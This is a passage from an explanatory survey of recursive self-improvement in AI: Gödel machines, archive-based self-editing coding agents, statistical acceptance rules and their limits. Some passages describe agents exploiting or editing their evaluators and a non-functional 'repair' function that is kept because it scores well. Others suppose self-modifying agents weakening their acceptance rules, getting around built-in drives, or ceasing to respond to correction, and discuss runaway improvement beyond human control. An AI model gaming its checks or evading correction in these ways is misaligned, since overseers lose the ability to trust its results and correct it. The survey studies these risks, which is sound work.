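The main reply to these arguments is that practical systems aren't closed, because they can run code, measure things and acquire hardware. In his survey of self-improving software, Yampolskiy left open whether an isolated system could recursively improve itself. He noted that the answer affects which safety measures would work during experiments with early versions.

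Running code improves a system's feedback, even if it provides no new facts about the outside world. Zenil counts running a Python script as a source of new knowledge, but not a language model's prediction of the script's output. But many systems built on language models now both predict and run code. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes an AI system that, after a single instruction, trained the largest language model it could in its current environment. When he asked it to improve the new model, it tried and evaluated various changes, apparently with some success. The result was still far less capable than the system that made it, which Conitzer found unsurprising given the limited computing power available.

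A system can be independent of people and still learn from the world. An automated laboratory could collect new measurements every day without human help, and these would provide information that the system couldn't have worked out for itself. Zenil's argument for decay wouldn't apply to such a laboratory, because the argument treats an autonomous system as one that learns mainly from its own output.

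However, measurements don't necessarily expand what the system can compute. Lu shows that no fixed, finite set of results can make an uncomputable task computable, because a programmer could have written the same results into the original code. A system could learn from such results which of two drugs works better and still be unable to solve the halting problem.

More hardware gives a system greater speed and capacity. Yampolskiy reports Hall's suggestion that an AI would do better to earn money and buy improved hardware or software than to improve itself directly, because it couldn't compete with a company like Intel. A faster chip may let the system find software improvements that previously took too much computation to find, though it doesn't make the system a better chip designer. Such a system would still depend on its suppliers. Conitzer considers a process in which people have to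 keep providing hardware or approving the next step, while AI does everything else. He warns that people might stop understanding what they were approving and let the process continue because the AI had argued that it was safe.

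## How do working systems decide which self-changes to keep?

A system that can run code and measure results can test a change before deciding whether to keep it, so it doesn't need a target theorem. It still needs an acceptance rule, and the rules researchers have tried differ mainly in what they measure and in what happens to changes that do badly.

### Undoing changes that didn't speed up reward

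Schmidhuber was working on such a rule six years before he described the Gödel machine. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) considers a learner that can't start over. Its *policy* determines what it does next, and some of its actions change the policy. Before each change, the learner saves the old values on a stack, a list from which it can remove only the latest entry. Every so often it runs a check, the *success-story algorithm*, which also adds a tag to the stack recording the time and the total reward so far.

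Let t be the present, t′ the time of the latest tag, and t″ the time of the tag below it, or 0 if there is none. R(t) is the total reward up to time t. The latest changes survive only if

[R(t) − R(t′)] / (t − t′) > [R(t) − R(t″)] / (t − t″)

Reward must have come in faster since t′ than since t″. If it hasn't, the algorithm restores the policy as it was at t′, removes that tag and repeats the test on the tag below.

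Suppose a learner earns 50 points in its first 100 steps, makes change A, and earns 80 points in the next 100. It has earned 0.8 points a step since A, compared with 0.65 over its whole life, so the algorithm keeps A. The learner then makes change B and earns 60 points in the next 100 steps. The rate since B is 0.6, lower than the 0.7 since A, so the algorithm undoes B. It keeps A because 0.7 is still higher than the lifetime rate, which is now 0.63. If the learner had earned only 10 points after B, the rate since A would have been 0.45, lower than the lifetime rate of 0.47, and the algorithm would have undone both changes.

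A therefore gets the credit or blame for everything that happens after it. This is deliberate, since an early change may be valuable mainly because it makes later ones possible. Time spent on learning also counts, as it does in the Gödel machine.

The algorithm guarantees that each surviving change marks the start of a lasting increase in the rate of reward, measured up to the latest check, but not that the increase will continue. The learner experiences each change only once, so if rewards happen to become easier to get just after a harmful change, that change will survive. Schmidhuber and colleagues accept that the algorithm can't ensure steadily rising reward or find the best policy.

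The learner can change how it learns and when it runs the check, but it cannot change its goal or the rule for undoing changes. One version learns by universal search. When it solves a problem, it raises the probability of the instructions that worked, which can greatly shorten later searches. The new probabilities can also make later problems harder to solve, and in that case the check can undo the change.

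### Small changes on trial

Steunebrink's alternative to proof, which he calls experience-based AI, also judges changes by what follows them, but it judges much smaller changes. Steunebrink (2017), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, gives five rules for self-modifications:

- They are fine-grained, so each one alters very little.
- They are additive, so new knowledge joins the old instead of overwriting it.
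- They are tentative.
- The system rates them over time.
- The system can reverse them.

For example, a delivery robot might add the rule "if a trolley is blocking corridor A, corridor B is faster". The old route stays in memory. Each time the robot uses the new rule, it compares the journey time with its prediction and adjusts the rule's rating. If the rating falls too low, it drops the rule. Steunebrink calls this a backward-looking "proof" of improvement, because the evidence comes only after the change.

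Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, write that this approach "trivializes" the search for beneficial and safe self-modifications. It does make candidates easy to find, but a system that makes only small changes may never reach a large redesign that helps only once it is complete. Reversing a change also doesn't always reverse its effects. For example, a robot can drop a rule that caused a collision, but it can't undo the collision.

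Steunebrink and colleagues point out that proofs also can't correct a badly chosen utility function. Their system would also start with goals it can't delete, which they call drives. They admit that careful programming can't stop it from getting around these drives in other ways, such as altering its own hardware, so they rely heavily on teaching the system and testing how well it understands its constraints. Their working example, AERA, is a proof of concept, and they expect better systems to replace it.

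### An archive of agents

Language models that write code have made much larger self-modifications practical. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a coding agent that rewrites itself and tests the results. They argue that, in practice, most such changes can't be proven beneficial. For instance, a new testing tool might help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another.

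Each agent consists of a language model and some Python code, which contains the prompts, tools and procedures that the model works with. The agent can edit the code but not the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with an archive of one simple agent and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
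3. The parent makes that improvement in its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest children go on to another 140.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive along with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

A child can therefore join the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. The score matters when the system chooses the next parent. An agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and already has n working children gets the weight

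w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of selection is proportional to w. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that the system has rarely used. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has ten children has a weight of 0.045. One that solves only 20% but has no children has a weight of 0.047, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds, producing one new agent in each. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks from real Python projects, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on 50 tasks and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The underlying models are now old, so the gains are more informative than the final scores.

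The improvements were changes that a human programmer might have made. The first agent could only view or replace whole files, while later ones could view selected lines and replace specific text. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best.

Some of these improvements also helped with other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 59.5%. The difference was much smaller for the agent from the Polyglot run, which scored 36.8% on Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 35.6% for the first agent.

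To find out which parts of the design mattered, Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed or changed them one at a time:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. On SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, and a rule requiring improvement at every step would have discarded both. A Gödel machine could also accept a temporary loss, but only if it could prove that the loss would lead to a larger gain later.

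The version in which the first agent makes every edit tests whether recursion helps, because its editor never improves. It still raised the SWE-bench score from 20% to 39%, so 19 of the 30 points the full system gained didn't require it to get better at improving itself. The other 11 points are evidence that recursion helped, but a run of the full system on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version with the fixed editor. Zhang, Hu and colleagues reply that a more expensive method is still preferable if the cheaper one stops improving, and the cheaper version's gains did taper off quickly.

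The acceptance rule doesn't include any of these costs. The better agents also tended to cost more to run, but their higher cost didn't affect their chance of becoming parents. A Gödel machine, by contrast, would count every step of computation against the benefit of a rewrite.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that is better at programming is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's runs, the correlation (1 would mean perfect prediction) was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. For SICA, a similar system that always modifies its best agent so far, the figures were 0.44 and 0.27.

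An agent's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how well its later versions will perform. The score measures only how well the agent performs now, whereas the Gödel machine's target theorem compares two whole futures, including all later rewrites.

Wang and colleagues estimate an agent's prospects from its *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The quantity they want is the expected performance of the best agent that the clade will contain when the search ends. Their estimate is the share of tests that the clade has passed so far:

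estimate = passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade)

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests, and each of its two children passes 20 of 60. Agent B passes only 24, but its two children pass 33 and 36. A's clade, meaning A and its descendants, has passed 70 of 180 tests, or 39%, and B's has passed 93, or 52%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be more likely to choose A as the next parent, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine would be more likely to choose B.

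The system also separates making agents from testing them. It repeats the following steps until its budget runs out:

1. If it has run N tests and has no more than N^0.6 agents, it makes a new agent. Otherwise it runs another test.
2. To choose a parent, it draws a random success rate for every agent from the range that its clade's results make plausible. The agent with the highest draw modifies itself, and the child joins the tree.
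3. To choose an agent to test, it makes similar draws from each agent's own results. The winner attempts one more task.

With this rule, the tree has about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800. The system can quickly stop testing an unpromising agent, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each child on a whole batch of tasks. The draws also become less random towards the end, so the system shifts from exploring to using what it has found.

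The clade estimate predicted descendants' success better than individual scores did, with correlations of 0.78 on the SWE-bench tasks and 0.63 on Polyglot. To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues left out each agent's own tests and the branch that contained its best descendant. These correlations are weighted toward agents with more test results. If every agent counts equally, the advantage on SWE-bench is much smaller, with a correlation of 0.51 compared with 0.44 for SICA's measure.

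#### The link to the Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew the exact value of every clade could act as a Gödel machine. The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- Only the performance of the final agent matters, and the system earns no reward along the way.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it takes the test or on what happened before.
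- The machine has complete axioms and full knowledge of its utility function.
- The budget is finite and known, and each self-modification uses exactly one unit of it.
- Finding proofs uses none of the budget.

In this setting, the machine has a parent and one child at each step and must decide which to keep and modify next. It can't return to an agent it has given up, so everything it can still achieve lies in the clade of the agent it keeps. The value of that clade is therefore exactly the expected result of keeping the agent. The best decision is to keep the agent whose clade has the higher value, or the parent if the two values are equal.

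The proof is sound, but its assumptions remove most of the difficulties of building a Gödel machine. It assumes that proof search uses no resources, the axioms are complete, and nothing happens in the world while the machine is thinking. The theorem also requires exact values and doesn't limit the harm that a wrong estimate could do. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, the working system, has only test results from existing agents. A new agent has no descendants, so the estimate for it is based only on its own tests. The system tries to estimate the right quantity but lacks the Gödel machine's guarantee.

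#### Results

Wang and colleagues gave three systems the same starting agent and up to 800 tests each. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, where the starting agent scored 40%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and SICA 50%. The first two differ by two tasks, which could easily be chance. The difference in computation is clearer, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231. On Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine again scored highest and used about a seventh of the Darwin Gödel Machine's processor time.

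In a longer run of 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the agent's score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks, 93 of which were also in the first set. On the 207 new tasks, it scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, using the same language model. The improvement therefore carried over to new tasks, where the agent roughly matched the human design.

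Wang and colleagues also looked at the code the agents wrote. They highlight one agent that seemed to have learned to make several self-modifications in response to a single instruction. But the repair function in the printed code doesn't repair anything. When a module is missing, for example, it only records that it "would attempt to install" the module. A proof searcher would have to prove that such a function was worth adding, whereas a system that selects agents by their scores can keep it as long as it does little harm.

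### Editing the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the step that suggests what to improve. People wrote that step for programming tasks, and a language model separate from the agent carries it out. Some systems let the agent edit this step too.

*Gödel Agent* (2024) presents an early example, in which a language model can rewrite the logic that controls its own behaviour. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the system does this by monkey patching, which means replacing parts of a program while it is running. The system relies on tests instead of proofs, and in principle it can explore every possible agent design. *Gödel Agent* presents its experiments as a demonstration that recursive self-improvement is feasible, but also repeats Yampolskiy's warning about growing complexity.

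*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents the most thoroughly tested successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, called DGM-Hyperagents. A *hyperagent* is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that can rewrite both the task agent and itself. DGM-Hyperagents otherwise follows the Darwin Gödel Machine, with an archive and a similar rule for choosing parents.

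Both parts of the program are open to change, including their prompts, tools, memory and how often they call the language model. The language model, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of rounds and the choice of parents stay fixed, although Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let hyperagents edit the choice of parents in preliminary experiments. They fixed the evaluator partly so that an agent couldn't raise its score by changing the test. Because so much is held constant, the description of such systems as "fully open-ended" in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) seems too strong.

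This arrangement is similar to that of the agent that can replace its suggester but not its checker. The meta agent doesn't have to prove that its successor reasons well, because the same outside evaluator tests every successor. This avoids the Löbian obstacle, but a test score is much weaker evidence than a proof.

#### Did the system get better at improving?

On the full Polyglot set, the system raised its score from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The advantage of an editable meta agent was clearer outside programming. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and another was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The scores below are medians of five runs, on test tasks that the agents hadn't seen:

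| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| The first meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The difference between DGM-Hyperagents and the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant, so the system did about as well as a human-designed improvement procedure without needing people to adapt it to each task. The zeros for paper decisions exaggerate the gain, though. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and some of the system's early progress came from fixing the format.

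Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the meta agents had learned anything general. They took hyperagents from the first two tasks, froze their meta agents, and had them build agents for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, the best graders had a median accuracy of 63%, whereas those built by the original meta agent scored 0%. Transferring only the task agent gave 10%, while transferring only the meta agent gave 62%, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, the part that makes improvements.

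This is good evidence that a system can improve its own ability to improve. Some of the reasons are visible in the code. The hyperagents had started keeping records of which changes worked and notes on what to try next. According to one note, the latest version accepted 94% of papers because an earlier correction had gone too far.

The advantage shrank considerably over a longer run. After 200 rounds of self-modification, the hyperagents with earlier experience reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience gave them a head start, but the experiment didn't show that it let them reach a higher level in the end. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results don't establish self-accelerating or unbounded improvement.

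#### Other variations

Other systems can change different parts of the process. Live-SWE-Agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* also covers, rewrites its tools while working on a task. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes MetaSkill-Evolve, which has a fast loop that improves the agent's skills and a slow loop that improves the skill controlling the fast loop. Turing Post reports on Metaⁿ, which keeps adding layers that improve the agent's strategy. Hyperagents don't need such layers because the meta agent can edit itself.

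Gains can also be large without being recursive. The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that an agent changed the code around the language model Kimi K3, which then solved 79 of 89 tasks instead of 69. The changes included better ways to retry failed steps and detect loops. But the result doesn't show whether the improved system was better at finding the next change.

The survey by Chen and colleagues distinguishes bounded self-refinement, in which a fixed outside evaluator judges the changes, from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed outside standard. Nearly all the papers it covers are about the bounded kind. Hyperagents fall between the two, because they edit the machinery but not the standard. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a paradox that as self-improvement methods become more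 open-ended, researchers have to find ways to stop the improvement from degenerating.

### Comparison with the Gödel machine

| System | Evidence required | Scope of change | Reversibility | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | A proof that switching now has higher expected utility than continuing | All of its software, including the proof searcher | No automatic undo | With consistent axioms, switching is better than waiting for the current searcher to find an alternative; the axioms must also be true of the world |
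| Success-story algorithm | Faster reward since the change than over a longer period | The policy, including its learning methods; the goal and the undo rule stay fixed | Automatic, starting with the latest change | Surviving changes mark past increases in the rate of reward |
| Experience-based AI | Good ratings over time | Small pieces of knowledge; the built-in drives stay fixed | The system can reverse each change, but not always its effects | None in advance |
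| Darwin Gödel Machine | A working child that can still edit code; its score affects how often it becomes a parent | The agent's code; the model, tests, suggestion step and choice of parents stay fixed | Earlier agents stay in the archive | None |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Test results from the agent's whole clade, which affect how often it becomes a parent | The agent's code; the model, tests and search procedure stay fixed | Earlier agents stay in the tree | None for the working system; the theorem requires exact clade values |
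| DGM-Hyperagents | A working child; its score affects how often it becomes a parent | The agent's code and its improvement procedure; the model, tasks, evaluator, budget and, in the main experiments, choice of parents stay fixed | Earlier agents stay in the archive | None |

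## What can testing not guarantee?

The Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems judge changes by their scores on a sample of tasks. These scores only estimate how well a program would do on all the tasks it might face. More testing can make the estimate more accurate, but even an exact score would cover only what the test measures.

### How much evidence does a small gain take?

Suppose the old and new versions of a program attempt the same n randomly chosen tasks, and each task is scored from 0 to 1. The difference between the two scores on any task lies between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a change that is really no better has at most a 5% chance of showing an average gain of

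√(2 × ln 20 / n)

or more. To certify an observed gain of one percentage point at this level, a system needs about 60,000 tasks. With 500 tasks, only observed gains of about 11 points pass. With 60 tasks, the number in the comparison between the Huxley-Gödel and Darwin Gödel Machines, it takes about 32 points.

A true gain of one point will look smaller than one point in about half of all samples, so a system needs even more tasks to catch such gains. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula by which about 180,000 tasks are enough for a true one-point gain to pass at least 80% of the time.

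Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it allows for the most variable scores possible. Suppose both versions get the same result on 95% of tasks, while the new version alone solves 3% and the old one alone solves 2%. An exact test that counts only the tasks where the versions differ needs about 1,600 tasks in total to certify the one-point gain. Small changes to a program often leave most results unchanged, so the lower figure may be more realistic.

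With either method, halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed to confirm it. This is a problem for unbounded improvement because, if no score can exceed 1, the gains in an endless series must shrink towards zero, and confirming them takes more and more evidence.

### Testing many changes

The 5% error rate applies to a single test. If a system tests 100 useless changes at that rate, it will accept about five of them on average, and the chance that it accepts at least one is over 99%. If it also tests ten useful changes and accepts eight, about five of the 13 changes it accepts are useless.

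Choosing the highest score can be even more misleading. Suppose 80 versions of an agent would each solve half of their tasks in the long run, and the system tests each on its own random sample of 200 tasks. The best score will typically be 58% or 59%, even though no version is better than any other.

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) measured how often real agents accept changes that don't improve them. Their agents edited their own prompts, memory and procedures for 30 rounds, on two reading benchmarks and one programming benchmark. When the only requirement for accepting a change was a higher validation score, about 46% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement.

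A system can restore a guarantee by spreading a fixed *error budget* over all the tests it will ever run. If the budget is δ, the k-th test may have an error rate of at most

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)]

With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. The kth test gets a fraction 1/[k(k + 1)] of the budget. This fraction equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so all but the first and last terms cancel when the fractions are added, and the rates total less than 5%. The chance of at least one false acceptance can't exceed that total, however many changes the system tests.

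The price is that later changes need stronger evidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, the requirements are roughly as follows:

| Test | Allowed error rate | Tasks needed to certify an observed one-point gain | Smallest gain that passes with 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single test, no budget | 5% | 60,000 | 11 points |
| 1st | 2.5% | 74,000 | 12 points |
| 10th | 0.045% | 154,000 | 18 points |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 244,000 | 22 points |
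| Millionth | 5 × 10⁻¹²% | 613,000 | 35 points |

The number of tasks needed grows slowly, so a system that can keep enlarging its tests can go on accepting one-point gains for a long time. If it is limited to a fixed set of 500 tasks, it will miss more and more real improvements.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

The *Statistical Gödel Machine* of Wu and colleagues uses such a budget in place of the Gödel machine's proofs. Before each test, it fixes the candidate, the scoring rule and the allowed error rate. It then tests the candidate on new evidence and installs it only if it passes. Failed tests also use up part of the budget.

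If each test is valid, the probability that the machine ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement is at most δ. If the objective also stays the same, with probability at least 1 − δ the machine never gets worse. But "improvement" here means a higher expected score on one chosen measure, whereas the target theorem compares two whole futures. The machine also can't modify its own evaluator, test data or record of the budget.

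In one simulation, the Statistical Gödel Machine tuned a method for calculating areas under curves, with 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. A rule that accepted any candidate with a higher score on eight tasks made at least one harmful change in 76.5% of runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine made none and finished with a slightly higher success rate, 77.7% versus 75.8%, but it used about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% test for each change, without an overall error budget, also made no harmful changes and used fewer comparisons than the Statistical Gödel Machine.

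The budget had a clearer effect in a second simulation, where many of the proposed changes made no difference. It cut the share of runs with a false acceptance from about 4% to 0.2% or less. But nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that did nothing, and it also rejected more useful changes. Where the largest available gain was 0.10, the machine accepted 0.3 useful changes per run, compared with 1.3 for the ordinary test.

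A better test would have recovered only some of these. With 512 observations and the tenth candidate's error rate, any valid test would accept a gain of 0.10 at most 14.6% of the time. At an error rate of 5%, the best possible test would accept it 73% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also used the rule while training an image classifier. The first candidate was 11.9 points more accurate than the original on 25,000 test draws, and the machine installed it. The second had gained 0.4 points during development but was no better on the new draws, so the machine rejected it. This shows that the procedure works on a real model, but two decisions are too few to measure its error rate. Wu and colleagues don't count several earlier results as certified. In one, 30 paired training runs gave an average gain of 2.2 points, but the statistical bound was too loose to rule out a loss of 66 points.

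Gao and colleagues applied two versions of this rule to their agents, with only 200 validation tasks. One version never accepted a change, and the other accepted three across all its runs. Their own rule, TRUST, limits the expected *share* of accepted changes that are seriously harmful, rather than the chance of accepting even one, so each acceptance lets the system take a little more risk in later tests. With TRUST, only 2.8% of accepted changes brought no improvement, and the average gain was 24.8 points.

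The formal guarantee is much weaker than that result, since the settings allowed up to 30% of accepted changes, on average, to lower the true score by ten points or more. The simple higher-score rule still gained about 23.6 points on average and beat TRUST in two of the six combinations of benchmark and model, because it accepted many more of the useful changes along with the useless ones. Wrongly accepting a change may do little harm if the change has almost no effect or a later one makes up for it.

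Wu and colleagues prove that a system with this kind of lifetime budget will accept only finitely many changes if there is a fixed limit on how strongly any one test can favour a candidate. For tests of at most 512 yes-or-no observations, their bound on the expected number of accepted changes is 2⁵¹² × δ, which is far too large to help predict when a real system would stop. A system can also avoid this limit on accepted changes by making its tests larger over time.

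### Low error and no errors

Most of these guarantees concern an average over many tasks. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu gives a small example of a program that passes every test but is still wrong.

A program has to learn a hidden rule about whole numbers. The rule selects some of a number's last three binary digits, and its answer is 1 if an odd number of the selected digits are 1s, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the true rule selects the ones digit and the twos digit. The program tests the rule on 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, and gets the answers 0, 1 and 1. A rule that selects only the fours digit gives the same three answers, so these tests can't determine which rule is correct, even though the two rules give different answers for the number 1.

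The third question added no information because adding the binary digits of 3 and 5 without carrying gives those of 6, so the first two answers already determined the third. If the program asks about 1 instead, only the true rule fits, and the program is then right about every whole number. Three tests can therefore prove a program correct on infinitely many inputs if we already know the form of the rule.

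Lu proves that no general method can find a sufficient set of tests for arbitrary programs. Suppose one program always answers 0, and another answers 1 on input t if some program M has stopped within t steps, and 0 otherwise. If a general method could find a finite list of inputs guaranteed to reveal any difference between the two, running both programs on those inputs would solve the halting problem.

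Lu also ran experiments with hidden rules of 8, 12 and 16 digits. The learner received correct answers from a teacher and had to decide when it could do without one. In one setting, 99% of the questions came from a restricted set and 1% from the full range. Three ways of deciding gave very different results:

- A statistical rule let the learner stop once it had made no mistakes on 252 new questions. With up to eight attempts, this keeps the chance of accepting an error rate above 2% to at most 5%. The learner stopped in 91% of trials, with an average error of 0.3%.
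- A stricter rule made the learner wait until the randomly drawn questions had determined the hidden rule completely. It stopped in only 5% of trials, because the questions it still needed were so rare.
- When the learner could choose its own questions and knew which ones would settle the matter, it always found the exact rule. This took 12 questions on average, compared with 953 for the statistical rule.

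A learner can meet the 2% target with the wrong rule. If its rule is right for the whole restricted set, it will still get about half of the questions from the full range wrong, but those mistakes amount to only 0.5% of all questions. If these rare questions later became common, its error rate would rise towards 50%.

Stable answers are weaker evidence. Another method stopped when the learner's predictions no longer changed. When 10% of the questions came from the full range, nearly a third of trials ended with the learner's error rate above 2%.

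Rare disasters are especially hard to rule out by testing. A failure that occurs once in a thousand tasks has about a 61% chance of being missed in 500 tests. To be 95% confident that a failure is rarer than one in a million, testers need about three million tests without one. This supports Yudkowsky's argument for proof when a single bad change could be catastrophic.

### Errors that more data cannot correct

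A larger sample gives a more accurate score, but the score may measure the wrong thing. Suppose an agent fails 20 tasks in a pool of 500 and adds the answers to its memory. Its score on the pool rises by four percentage points, and repeated tests on random draws from that pool will correctly certify the gain, even if the agent is no better at any other task. Wu and colleagues therefore limit the certificate for their image classifier to accuracy on the pool they tested.

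An agent can also exploit the evaluator. A program that recognises the test inputs and looks up the expected outputs gets a perfect score, and repeating the same tests will not expose it. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from formal checkers, the strongest, to a model's judgement of its own work, the weakest. They report that demonstrated self-improvement follows this order, and that systems that reward themselves learn to exploit their own judges.

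A score can also guide real progress for a while and then stop being useful. *A-Evolve-Training*, by Shi, He and colleagues, describes an automated system that further trained a 30-billion-parameter language model for a public logic-puzzle competition. In each of four rounds, eight AI workers tried different training methods. Another AI agent then compared the results and rewrote the search plan for the next round.

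The system at first tried to raise an internal development score. In later rounds, candidates raised that score to a record 0.93–0.94, mainly by improving on equation puzzles, where accuracy rose from about 65% to as much as 82%. Their scores on the competition's public leaderboard did not improve. In response to this mismatch, the system began searching for methods that might lower the development score while raising the leaderboard score. Its final model scored 0.86, one point behind the best human entry, and ranked eighth of about 4,000.

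This shows that an automated system can detect that one of its measures has stopped working. But this system had an external leaderboard to compare with, and its designers had given it a fixed instruction to trust the leaderboard over the development score. The leaderboard is also a test, and if the system had optimised for it long enough, the leaderboard score might also have become a worse measure of general reasoning ability. The system would then have needed another signal to detect the problem.

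A change may also damage something that no test measures. For instance, the benchmark scores of self-editing agents poorly predicted how well their descendants would do. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes unexpected side effects in an agent for a digital avatar that handles customers' questions. Rules that corrected rare mistakes interacted with the agent's other instructions, so adding more rules didn't reliably improve the agent. The developers watched for such side effects and stopped the process early, but they could catch only the ones they measured.

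### Losing the ability to learn

An ordinary test may not show whether a change makes later learning less reliable. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) calls this problem the *utility-learning tension*. A change may raise an agent's utility on its current data while weakening the conditions that let it learn from limited data.

Their main theorem uses the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible a set of prediction rules is. It is the largest number of examples that the rules can fit under every possible labelling. Suppose a program labels points on a line as positive or negative by the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree d can fit any labels on d + 1 points, so their VC dimension is d + 1. If the labels are decided by coin tosses, a program using degree 499 can fit 500 of them perfectly but will be right about new points only half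 the time.

The theorem considers all the prediction rules that an agent could ever reach by modifying itself, and assumes that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. If the whole collection of rules has a finite VC dimension, and only then, a learner can be guaranteed to get close to the best rule using a number of examples that is known in advance and works for any distribution. It isn't enough for each version of the agent to have a finite dimension. Every version in the polynomial example has one, but the dimension of the whole collection is infinite if the degree can rise without limit.

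Learning can still succeed without this guarantee. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that large neural networks often do far better than worst-case theory predicts. To show that an agent would keep increasing its capacity without limit, they also assume that its utility function rewards capacity directly, and a designer could avoid using such a function.

Requiring proof would not by itself remove the tension. The agents in this model already accept a change only after proving that it raises their utility, but the proof covers only the change's immediate effect. A Gödel machine would also count the later losses if its axioms described them correctly.

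Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose a "Two-Gate" rule for accepting changes. A change must reduce the error on separate validation data by a set margin, and the new version must stay within a fixed collection of prediction rules whose VC dimension is below a limit. If the margin is large enough to allow for sampling error, then with high probability every accepted change reduces the true error by at least some amount τ.

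The rule also limits the number of improvements. If the agent starts with an error rate of 30%, the best rule in the collection has a rate of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the agent can accept at most 20 changes. The designers can raise the capacity limit as they collect more data, but each new limit needs its own guarantee.

These guarantees hold only if the agent doesn't change its acceptance rule. An agent might gain by weakening a rule that blocks changes it would benefit from, and a second rule to protect the first would need protection too. Wang, Dorchen and Jin don't claim to have solved this problem. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the same concern to human oversight, since an agent could modify itself in ways that make it stop responding to correction.

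## Does the failure of the ideal make runaway improvement unlikely?

If nobody can build a provably optimal, unbounded self-improver, one might conclude that AI can't improve itself out of human control. The reasoning would go like this:

1. Runaway improvement requires a system that proves its changes beneficial, chooses the best ones and continues without limit.
2. No real system can do all of that.
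3. Therefore runaway improvement won't happen.

The second premise is well supported, but the first is false. A process can lack all three properties and still go far beyond human ability, as AlphaZero did in chess. Nobody proved that its training steps would help or that its moves were the best available. Chess also has a ceiling, perfect play, but it turned out to be well above the best human players.

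Gao and colleagues also found that tests can drive large gains even when they let through many useless changes. Shrinking gains can compound to far more than they do in Chalmers's example. Suppose the first gain is 100% and each later gain is a tenth smaller than the one before, so the next two are 90% and 81%. This series also has a limit, but it is about 3,500 times the starting level, and the series passes 100 times that level after nine generations.

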